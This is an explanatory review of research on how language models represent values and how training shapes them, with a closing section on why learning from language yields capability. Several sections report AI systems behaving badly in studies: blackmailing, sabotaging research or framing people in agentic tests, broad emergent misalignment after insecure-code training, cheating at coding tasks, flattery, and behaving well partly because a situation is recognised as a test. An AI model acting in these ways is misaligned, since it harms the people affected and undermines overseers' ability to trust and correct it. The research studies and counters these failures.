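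Jiang and colleagues conclude that the resulting axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action. The score tracked the model's confidence on competition mathematics problems and fell just before the model changed its approach. Steering the model up the axis made it stick with its approach, and steering it down made it reconsider. The axis does not measure moral worth, so a model might well score high while carrying out a fraud that was going to plan. It does not seem to measure how desirable an option is either. After the model was trained to prefer a particular word, it scored higher when it used that word, but not when the word appeared in the user's message. Raising the score of an option in the user's message also didn't make the model choose it more often.

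### Emotion concepts

Emotions relate to values because people tend to want what pleases them and avoid what frightens them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels it. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the directions along which neutral text varies most.

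The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For instance, their activations changed when a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller instead of a safe one. But they tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, not the ongoing emotional state of the assistant or anyone else.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

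Steering confirmed that these vectors affect the model's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would go from choosing an activity half the time to choosing it 77% of the time with "blissful" or 15% with "hostile".

The stories were about invented characters, yet the vectors influenced what the model said it would itself prefer to do. This suggests that the assistant's choices draw on the same concepts the model uses to understand people. According to the abstract, the vectors also affect how often the model blackmails, flatters and cheats on tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything.

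### Do a model's preferences add up?

Another way to look for values is to ask a model to make many choices and see whether one ranking explains them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

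where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have utilities of 1.2 and 0.2 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

Utilities fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Linear probes could predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations, also more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, including some that nobody intended. Their best-known example is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

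An extreme exchange rate of this kind could come from a strong preference between countries, or from a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives. The calculation assumes that N lives in a country have a utility of a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With a = 1, a rate of ten to one requires a d of 2.3. With a = 0.1, it requires a d of only 0.23. If the two variances add up to 1, a model with that smaller difference would choose the favoured country only 59% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

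In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of statements is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A improves. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if its preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome got better.

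Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the comparisons, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1% and the smallest version, Nano, 25.3%. With reasoning, the figures were 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2%. The test is strict, since one small dip in six steps counts as a failure. But the results undermine the claim that coherence simply increases with scale, and they suggest that models compute some of their preferences when asked rather than retrieving stored ones.

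Even coherent preferences may not motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict new choices with 94% accuracy. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other models judged the results without knowing what was at stake. Work for outcomes the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time against work for outcomes it ranked low, a rate indistinguishable from chance.

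The models could do better when given a reason to. When they were told how important good work was, they produced the better version 76.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that the preferences didn't affect effort, but it doesn't show that the preferences were meaningless. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and others in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused.

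One comparison did show something like a value affecting the models' work. When winning would fund a harmful cause, the models did worse without being told to. Their work beat work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even with outright refusals excluded.

The method of asking therefore matters a great deal, as earlier work reviewed in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also found. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices between actions with uncertain results described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did. It also matters whose preferences a model is describing. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that models' estimates of what a person would pay for things don't fit a single utility function.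 That is a failure to model someone else's values, so it provides little evidence about the model's own.

### From a concept of kindness to being kind

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in many chat models. Finding a direction for kindness would not show that a model is kind. A kindness vector is the difference between two averages, one over kind replies and one over other replies, and it doesn't depend on how many replies went into each. A model that is kind in 1% of its replies could therefore have the same kindness vector as one that is kind in 99%.

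In the two-dimensional example, both models would have the vector (3, 1). The disposition is whatever brings the activations close to (5, 3), rather than (2, 2), when somebody needs help. In steering, the researcher adds the vector that the model would otherwise have to produce itself. Steering therefore shows what happens once the kindness direction is active, but not which situations lead the model to activate it.

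A better test would compare what a model does with what it can describe. Suppose an AI agent processing refunds notices that a customer has overpaid and hasn't complained. Researchers could check whether the kindness direction becomes active before the agent decides what to do, then remove it and see whether the agent still tells the customer. They would also ask the same model to write a story about a kind shopkeeper. If removing the direction ruined both the behavior and the story, they would have removed the concept of kindness. If the agent kept quiet but could still write the story, they would have found something closer to a disposition.

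The emotion results suggest that this separation could be difficult, since the same vectors both represent characters and influence the assistant's choices. A disposition to be kind may consist of the ordinary concept of kindness plus a connection that activates it when the assistant has to act. The weaker work for harmful causes is a promising case to study because the models changed their behaviour unprompted. Zhou and Ackerman did not look inside the models, so we don't know whether a moral direction was responsible.

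### Values compared with facts

On this evidence, values look easier to locate than facts. A model looks up a fact mainly at the tokens of its subject's name, or sometimes at the last position, and the lookup can involve several layers and more than one route. A value vector works at every token, in several languages and on many topics. Findings on both involve middle layers, but Qwen's moral features show that values are not always found there. For values as for facts, the layer where an intervention works may not be where the model stores them.

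The comparison also holds facts to a somewhat stricter standard than values. The fact that Michael Jordan played basketball is a connection between two concepts, and finding the direction for basketball doesn't locate that connection. A tendency to be kind would also be a connection, from signs that someone needs help to a kind reply. Value vectors are the equivalent of the basketball direction. Researchers have traced connections for facts, but they have not yet done the same for values by following a model's processing from a situation to a choice and changing only the link between them.

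## How does training decide which values a model acts on?

A base model can continue a fraudster's email as readily as a doctor's letter, because it learned to predict both. Post-training makes an assistant tell a customer that they have overpaid, but researchers disagree about what it changes inside the model.

On the *persona* account, a model learns many characters in pretraining, each with traits that tend to go together in text. Post-training then selects one of them, the helpful assistant, and adjusts it. Anthropic calls its version of this theory the persona selection model and uses it to explain why AI assistants behave so much like people. On the main rival account, post-training instills habits, each tied to the kind of situation in which the model learned it.

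The accounts differ most over what should happen when a model learns a narrow behaviour. If traits come bundled in characters, teaching a model one bad trait should also teach it others. If traits are separate habits, the bad behaviour should appear only in situations like those in the training data.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, its answers included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions selected to bring out this behaviour, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

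Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class.

The persona account can explain why the user's request matters. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model treats the assistant as 99 times as likely to be a conscientious programmer as a malicious one. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer would leave an unannounced security hole in 1% of answers and a malicious one in 50%. One insecure example cuts the odds from 99 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and another makes the malicious programmer about 25 times as likely. But if the user asks for insecure code, both programmers would write it, so the examples don't favour either. (Fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't calculate odds, so this is only an analogy.)

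If different kinds of bad advice select the same character, they should shift a model's values in the same way. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) tested this with Llama 8B and three datasets, on finance, medicine and sports, that cause emergent misalignment. The researchers projected the model's activations for each dataset onto the two main directions along which its value vectors vary. All three projections pointed in nearly the same direction, and the models trained on the datasets ranked values similarly. However, one of the two main directions mostly separates safety-related values from the rest, so the match may show only that all three datasets make a model less cautious.

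### Characters inside the model

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training that caused emergent misalignment. They found that the feature that best controlled the misalignment responds, in ordinary text, to the words of morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activation made a normal model misbehave, and decreasing it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, which suggests that the bad training had not entirely replaced the model's values.

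Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted "persona vectors" for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, much as others extract value vectors. When fine-tuning moved a model's activations along one of these vectors, the model tended to show more of that trait. Adding the "evil" vector during fine-tuning, then removing it before using the model, helped protect the model from acquiring the trait. The vector probably supplied the shift that the bad examples would otherwise have produced, so the weights did not have to change as much.

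In 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues described the assistant axis, which measures how closely a character resembles the default assistant. They recorded activations while models played several hundred characters and found that this resemblance was the main difference between the characters. Pushing a model away from the assistant's end of the axis made it more willing to take on other identities. This suggests that the assistant is one character among many, and that models represent it in much the same way as the others.

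Post-training seems to give the assistant a special status. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a post-trained Claude model and its base model. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading that message, its top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's top words at the same point were "pain", "now" and "feels", even though it went on to write a similar reply.

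Claude Sonnet 4.5 also seems to represent when it is playing a character other than Claude. While it played characters such as a cynic or a demon, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens just before its replies. They did not when the system prompt identified the model as Claude, and they never did in the base model.

However, the assistant's view doesn't always determine what the model writes. The researchers found pairs of outcomes between which Sonnet had a clear preference, then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the option it liked less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, so the preference was still readable in the model's activations, yet Sonnet went on to argue for the option it liked less in 88% of cases. When the researchers started its answer with a factual error instead, it nearly always corrected the error or stopped.

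### Which stage of training changes values?

OLMo 3 7B is a good model for studying how values change in training because its developers published a snapshot after each stage. After pretraining, they ran two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The first round taught it to reason in writing and the second to follow instructions. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The final stage was reinforcement learning.

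*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested the snapshots on 43,960 questions, each of which implicitly sets two values against each other. There were 265 values in all, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. An AI judge rated how far each answer favoured each of the two values, and the one with the higher rating won. The researchers then gave every value a score s, chosen so that

P(value i beats value j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)).

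For example, a value whose score is 1 higher than another's should win 73% of the contests between them.

OLMo's ranking of values changed most during instruction fine-tuning and preference optimisation, less during fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning. Instruction fine-tuning, which included safety examples, made the model safer by moving values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma up the ranking. Preference optimisation then partly reversed this gain in safety. After that stage, OLMo had learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs.

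Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because OLMo's version rewarded only answers that could be checked automatically. Rewarding good conduct might well change values more.

Much of the change in OLMo's values could also come from a habit of refusing requests. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the top-rated answers were often refusals, so a model that refuses more will seem to hold all of these values more strongly. The researchers rewrote the test with questions that models have less reason to refuse, and included no refusals among the example answers used for rating. The safety-related values still tended to change together, though less than before. The refusals may come from a more general caution, but it is hard to separate the two.

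The researchers also tried to predict the changes from the training data. For preference optimisation, they used the model's activations before that stage:

predicted shift in value k = average of (a_preferred − a_rejected) · v_k

Here a_preferred and a_rejected are the activations for the two answers in a pair, and v_k is the vector for the value. A large positive result means the preferred answers express the value more than the rejected ones. The predictions usually correlated with the actual changes, though the researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive. Using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions, so the influence on values seems to be spread across the whole dataset.

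The most suggestive case was a dataset of buggy code, which lowered some of OLMo's safety-related values. A separate model that compares texts by meaning could not predict this, because it detected only ordinary programming questions. OLMo's own activations predicted it moderately well. A dataset's effect on values therefore seems to depend on what the model being trained already associates with that data, as we would expect from the persona account.

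### Does post-training rewrite values or redirect them?

If post-training mostly redirects a model, the machinery for its old behaviour should still be there. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, looked for it with a method called activation stitching. They gave the same prompt to a fine-tuned model and to its precursor, the model before fine-tuning. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the precursor's at every token, then used the fine-tuned model's remaining layers to generate the answer, in effect joining the precursor's lower layers to the fine-tuned model's upper ones.

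They tried this on six chat models with 100 harmful requests. The later the join, the less the models refused. Refusals almost disappeared in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and fell by about half in three of the others. The refusal rate was halfway to the precursor's level when the join was 31% of the way through the layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, and 88% of the way through in Tülu 3 8B. The answers were mostly fluent, except that Llama 2 often wrote nonsense when the join was later.

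The reversal depended on the precursor's activations for the particular prompt, not on disruption alone. At a layer where stitching cut Llama 2's refusal rate to 28%, random noise of the same size left it at 98%, and adding the average difference between the two models' activations left it at 94%.

Stitching can also partly undo bad training. A Qwen 2.5 14B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to general questions 35.6% of the time. Stitching at layer 20 reduced this to 5.0%. The model's medical advice also improved, but scored only 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the original model. So the broad misalignment is partly separable from the habit of giving bad medical advice that produced it, although in this model the separation was clear at only one layer. Sharma and Trivedi discuss work by Zhao and others (2026), who restored alignment in similar models by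 replacing activations only at the formatting tokens before each user's message.

These results fit redirection, but they are weaker evidence for it than they may appear. The lower layers of a stitched model come from the precursor, so they may supply the old behaviour themselves. Sharma and Trivedi also warn that stitching doesn't locate a behaviour. A reversal could mean that fine-tuning changed only the layers below the join, or that the layers above it can't overcome the precursor's activations. When Sharma and Trivedi stitched in the opposite direction, some behaviours took many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

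The experiments show that after safety fine-tuning, a model's upper layers can still turn the precursor's activations into a fluent answer to a harmful request. Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by comparing individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with the same neurons in the base versions. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in pretraining.

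Developers can also make the upper layers more resistant to altered activations from lower layers. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama 3.1 8B to recover and refuse after they stitched in its precursor's activations at layer 10. On new harmful requests, this training raised the refusal rate under stitching from 54.8% to 95.4%, while ordinary refusal training raised it only to 60.6%. It also raised the refusal rate against 26 real jailbreak techniques from 51.0% to 74.6%. Most current post-training is probably better described as "redirection", but this experiment suggests that how thoroughly a value takes hold depends on the training method.

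### Teaching reasons

Most safety training shows a model how to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared this with teaching a model why some behaviour is better. Their main tests put an AI agent in a fictional situation where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time on average.

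The researchers think this happened because nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 models used chats without tools, so when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one scenario, the model misbehaved much more when the AI it played had a name other than Claude. That fits the persona account, but a habit of behaving well triggered by the word "Claude" would produce the same result.

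They then trained Sonnet 4 further on several kinds of example:

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers had the model write its answers under extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The AI always did the right thing in both sets of about 30 million tokens, so the difference between 15% and 3% came from how it explained itself.

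The advice examples are less like the tests because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Claude wrote a first answer to each user, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

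Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour matters more than teaching it the actions. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, since the rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways. Still, 3 million tokens of advice about other people's problems improved behaviour on the tests more than 30 million tokens of correct behaviour in situations like the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broad automated audit, where training on dilemmas like the tests did little to reduce misbehaviour.

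The researchers also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, all written for the purpose, in a step similar to further pretraining. After some ordinary chat training, the best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about ordinary but difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

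The stories narrated the thoughts of characters with good "mental health", who could, for example, set boundaries and stay calm. The researchers aren't sure whether these features mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. Either way, text about how AI characters behave changed how the assistant behaved, so the result is better evidence for the persona account than the effect of the name is.

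Later reinforcement learning on harmlessness preserved the improvements and added to them. But the models still answered somewhat differently when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what the model itself believes. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to value without fully adopting those values.

### Practising reflection

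Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would say about its conduct. Their method, counterfactual reflection training, builds on the J-space results. If a model reasons silently with concepts it is ready to put into words, then changing what it would say when asked should also change how it reasons when it isn't asked.

Researchers took 10,000 tasks from Claude's reinforcement learning, had Claude Haiku 4.5 start each one, and stopped it at a random point. In some cases it had already done something wrong or had a chance to. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce good answers, they showed the model 20 principles from the constitution and asked it to apply them to the task in its own words. They removed the principles from the final examples and trained the model only on the answers, so they never directly trained it to act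 well in the tasks.

The model behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-lens while it worked, and removing the vectors for these words undid most of the improvement. This is stronger evidence about mechanism than *Teaching Claude Why* provides, because the researchers changed the model's internal representations as well as its training data. It also comes close to showing how a situation leads to a choice, which had been missing.

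### How far does the training carry over?

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This view is close to the rival account, in which training installs local habits.

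Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that MacDiarmid and others had trained on documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks, then by reinforcement learning on coding. The model learned to cheat and, as the persona account predicts, also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Later safety training made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as a coding agent. When it began a reply to an ordinary coding request with "I", words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the J-lens, but they did not appear for requests unrelated to coding.

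A model may also behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test. Sonnet 4.5 is one of two released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail scenario, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But in 71% of those runs, it wrote that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour was not just a response to being tested.

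Some other training has carried over well to new settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

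Training that doesn't consist of explanations can also have broad effects. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations also improved results on other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

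Variety in the training data may explain some of these differences. The models that read each invented biography in only one wording relied on accidental cues. Similarly, a model that learns to be good only in chats could tie its good behaviour to cues unrelated to ethics, such as having no tools. Kutasov and colleagues tested a remedy by adding tools and more varied system prompts to some of their safety training, without changing the users' requests. The model's behaviour as an agent improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for those requests.

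## Does learning from language explain why these models are so capable?

Post-training shapes how an assistant behaves, but it requires a capable base model, which gets its abilities mainly by predicting text. The same kind of network can also learn from images, video or games, but the systems that can discuss contract law, plumbing and a friend's bad mood all learned from language. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks that learning from language helps explain this range.

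### Rothschild's argument

In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) argues that language makes general reasoning "computationally tractable", meaning that a computer of realistic size can do it. The argument has three premises.

The first is that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across domains. A domain is a subject such as number, location, causation or what other people want. A system reasons across domains if it draws reasonably good conclusions in many of them, can combine them in a single inference, and does more than repeat its training data. Rothschild deliberately sets the bar low. In one example, GPT-4o had to say what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the short leg and might fall off. (This assumes that the roll is lying on its side, but it is a sensible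 answer.)

Systems trained without language had much narrower skills in 2024. Game-playing programs needed hundreds of hours of practice at each new video game, whereas people learn quickly because they already know a lot about the world. No network had learned how objects and people behave from video alone, and even OpenAI's video generator Sora relied on a language model. Rothschild says that a video system with no language training would refute the premise if its predictions showed a good grasp of causes, agents and numbers, as would a program that learned new games as fast as people do. In a note added in 2026, Rothschild accepts that newer models trained on video deserve discussion but doubts that they change the basic argument.

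Rothschild calls the development of AI an experiment on what language does for thought, but the experiment has no control group, because companies have put far more effort into text than into other kinds of data. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a paper on video as a basis for decision-making, that text and video are both abundant online but that developers have not used them equally. So the first premise could be true partly because developers have put more effort into text.

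The second premise is that language is abstract and compact. Suppose someone steals your bicycle. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" has 24 letters without spaces, which is 192 bits at 8 bits per letter. A 15-second video of the theft, at ordinary video-call quality, takes about 12 million bits, or 62,500 times as many. The video also shows the thief's coat and how the lock was broken, but you don't need those details if all you need to know is that the bicycle is gone. Language is unusual because it is compact and can also describe almost anything, whereas chess notation is compact but can describe only chess.

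The third premise connects this compactness to reasoning. Rothschild argues that predicting the next word is easier than predicting the next frame of a video because there are far fewer possible words than possible frames. A network that watches the theft also has to pick out the bicycle, the owner and the thief before it can infer anything about them, whereas a network that reads the sentence is given these categories.

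### Do fewer bits make prediction easier?

The number of possibilities is a poor guide to how hard something is to predict. A fair coin has only two outcomes, but one bit of uncertainty. If there are about a million possible next frames, but one has a 99% chance and the rest share the remaining 1% equally, the uncertainty is only about 0.28 bits. Rothschild concedes in a footnote that the probabilities matter, not the number of options.

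The figure of 192 bits also leaves out most of the knowledge needed to understand the message. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a word to an index into a codebook that the speaker and listener share. The word "bicycle" doesn't mention wheels, so the listener has to know that bicycles have them. The sentence can be short because its reader already knows about bicycles, ownership and theft. A language model starts without this codebook and has to build one from text, using billions of weights. The bicycle example therefore shows that language can convey a lot in a few bits once you know it, but not how a network learns so much from language in the first place.

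Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a better measure for this purpose. They divide the information in a dataset into structure that a learner can extract and randomness that it cannot predict, given a limit on its computing power. Among all the models P that can run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the model's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data X using the model. For the best model, the first term is the data's "epiplexity," or learnable structure, and the second is the randomness that remains.

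One can estimate the structure roughly from a training run. At each step, take the model's prediction error on new data, subtract the error that the finished model would make on the same data, and add up the differences. Here are three invented cases:

| Data | Error at each step (bits) | Finished model's error | Estimated structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase repeated | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |
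| Random letters | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary prose | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 5 | 15 |

The repeated phrase is the easiest to predict, but the prose teaches the model more.

Finzi and colleagues found the same thing with patterns that take the same number of bits to write down. They used rows of 64 black or white cells, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Networks had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned to predict it perfectly under one rule and made no progress under another. Under a third, they kept improving with more computing power, and this rule produced by far the most learnable structure.

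A chess experiment is even stronger evidence against the idea that data is useful because it is easy to predict. The researchers trained one model on games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second model had the harder prediction task, because guessing the moves from the final position is harder than working out the position from the moves, yet it learned more structure. It later solved chess puzzles about as well as the first model and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

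Finzi and colleagues compared natural datasets and found the most structure in web text, followed by chess games. A set of small images had the most total information but the least structure, because over 99% of its information was random detail, such as the exact shade of a pixel. Language also ranked first in estimates for much larger datasets.

These results support Rothschild's conclusion but suggest a different reason for it. Text is good to learn from because so much of what makes it hard to predict is worth learning. To predict the word after "the killer was" in a murder mystery, a model has to work out who did it. However, the estimates compare equal numbers of tokens, and a text token doesn't cover the same amount of the world as an image token. The estimates also depend on the network being trained, so one with more computing power might find structure in images that these networks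 missed. And learning more structure doesn't guarantee that a model can use it on a particular new task.

### Abstractions that other people worked out

A language could be compact and still be useless for reasoning. If it had a short word for "bicycle or Tuesday" and another for "stolen or damp", its sentences would take few bits, but its categories wouldn't help anyone predict anything. So it matters how languages came to have the words they do.

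In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue that people who learn a language acquire thousands of abstractions without having to discover them, because earlier generations worked them out and kept the useful ones. Number words are an example. Very few people could invent a system of number words, but almost any child can learn one. People who lack number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if everyone around them counts. On this view, a network that learns to predict text well enough is also learning a compressed model of the world as people see it.

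Learning from language would explain why language models acquire abilities that many researchers thought were prerequisites for learning a language. One is inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Another is systematicity, which means that anyone who understands "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". An untrained network has neither ability. Lupyan and colleagues expect systems without language to match the intelligence of other animals but to struggle with analogies, sophisticated reasoning about other minds, and skills unrelated to survival.

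The roboticist Sergey Levine gives a less flattering explanation in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). He argues that these models may not have learned about the world the way people do. People learn from experience and write down some of the results. A language model learns from that writing, which Levine likens to a very indirect brain scan. It can reproduce parts of human thinking without the learning process that produced them. Video shows the world but not what people concluded from it, so a model trained on video has to draw those conclusions itself. Levine thinks this is why video models had not matched the success of language models.

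Levine's view overlaps with Rothschild's more than this suggests. In a 2025 interview, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to imagine trying to predict everything seen by a camera pointed out of the window. A person could spend decades studying how ice particles move in the clouds without ever getting to the pedestrians. In text, people have already narrowed the scene down to what they care about. But Levine thinks a goal can do this too. A robot that has to wash the dishes has a reason to attend to the plate and ignore the clouds, so language may not be the only way to filter out irrelevant detail.

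Language sometimes leaves out the part that matters. People who describe a face in words later find it harder to recognise. Xie and Alanwar say this effect has been repeated, though its size depends on when people give the description. The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University call text a "lossy compression of reality" and treat this as a reason to train on more than text. Rothschild admires the same compression.

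The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues go further than Levine in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They compare these models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and nobody thinks this makes the market an intelligent agent. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the people who rated the model's answers in training. They write that the learning algorithms "are not really the key to the models' success". One of the colleagues, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, wrote in 2025 that language models are more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds.

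The comparison to a library is right about where the models' knowledge came from. It is less convincing about what they do with that knowledge, because a library has no answer to a question that none of its books addresses. Levine gives a small example of a model going beyond its sources. A language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet when asked, even though dictionaries use that alphabet to show how single words sound and hardly anyone writes whole texts in it.

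### Three explanations

This debate mixes three explanations. One is that language is a good *format* because it drops irrelevant detail and divides the world into pieces that a network can recombine. Another is that text is a *record of thought*, containing people's conclusions and often the steps by which they reached them. The third is *scale*. Perhaps a large enough network with a general learning method would do well on any rich data, and text was the first kind that was plentiful and needed little compute to process.

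Web text can't be used to separate these explanations, because it has all three advantages: its format is compact, people wrote it to express what they thought, and there are trillions of words of it. One test would be to train a model on a billion sentences produced by a computer simulation of a kitchen, such as "The cup slides off the shelf" and "The cup breaks." These have the format of language, but nobody's reasoning went into any particular sentence. If the format is enough, the model should learn to reason well about kitchens and perhaps about other things. If a model mainly needs a record of thought, this one should do much worse than one trained on an equal amount of human writing. The test would be imperfect, since on Lupyan's account even the words "cup" and "shelf" are products of human thought.

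Some studies vary one factor at a time. Han and colleagues taught text-trained models to use images, keeping the format and scale the same for every source of text, so the content must explain why reasoning-heavy text helped more than most. Chess games came second to web text in estimates by Finzi and colleagues. They are also a record of human decisions, in a notation that can't express anything else.

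The format of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues estimated much more learnable structure in the same images when a program first replaced small patches with entries from a fixed list. This supports the idea behind Rothschild's explanation, that discarding detail helps a learner, but it also shows that a program can discard detail without using language.

Models also agree with people most when a problem comes as text. *CogGym* (2026) compared models' answers with people's in many psychology experiments. On average, the models accounted for 39% of the variation in people's answers when the experiment used text, 29% when it used images and 14% when it used video. But the best model did about equally well on text (59%) and images (58%). The paper suggests that video is also harder for other reasons, such as its length and the difficulty of tracking moving objects. So some of the advantage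 of text probably comes from the other models' weak vision, rather than anything special about language as a format for reasoning.

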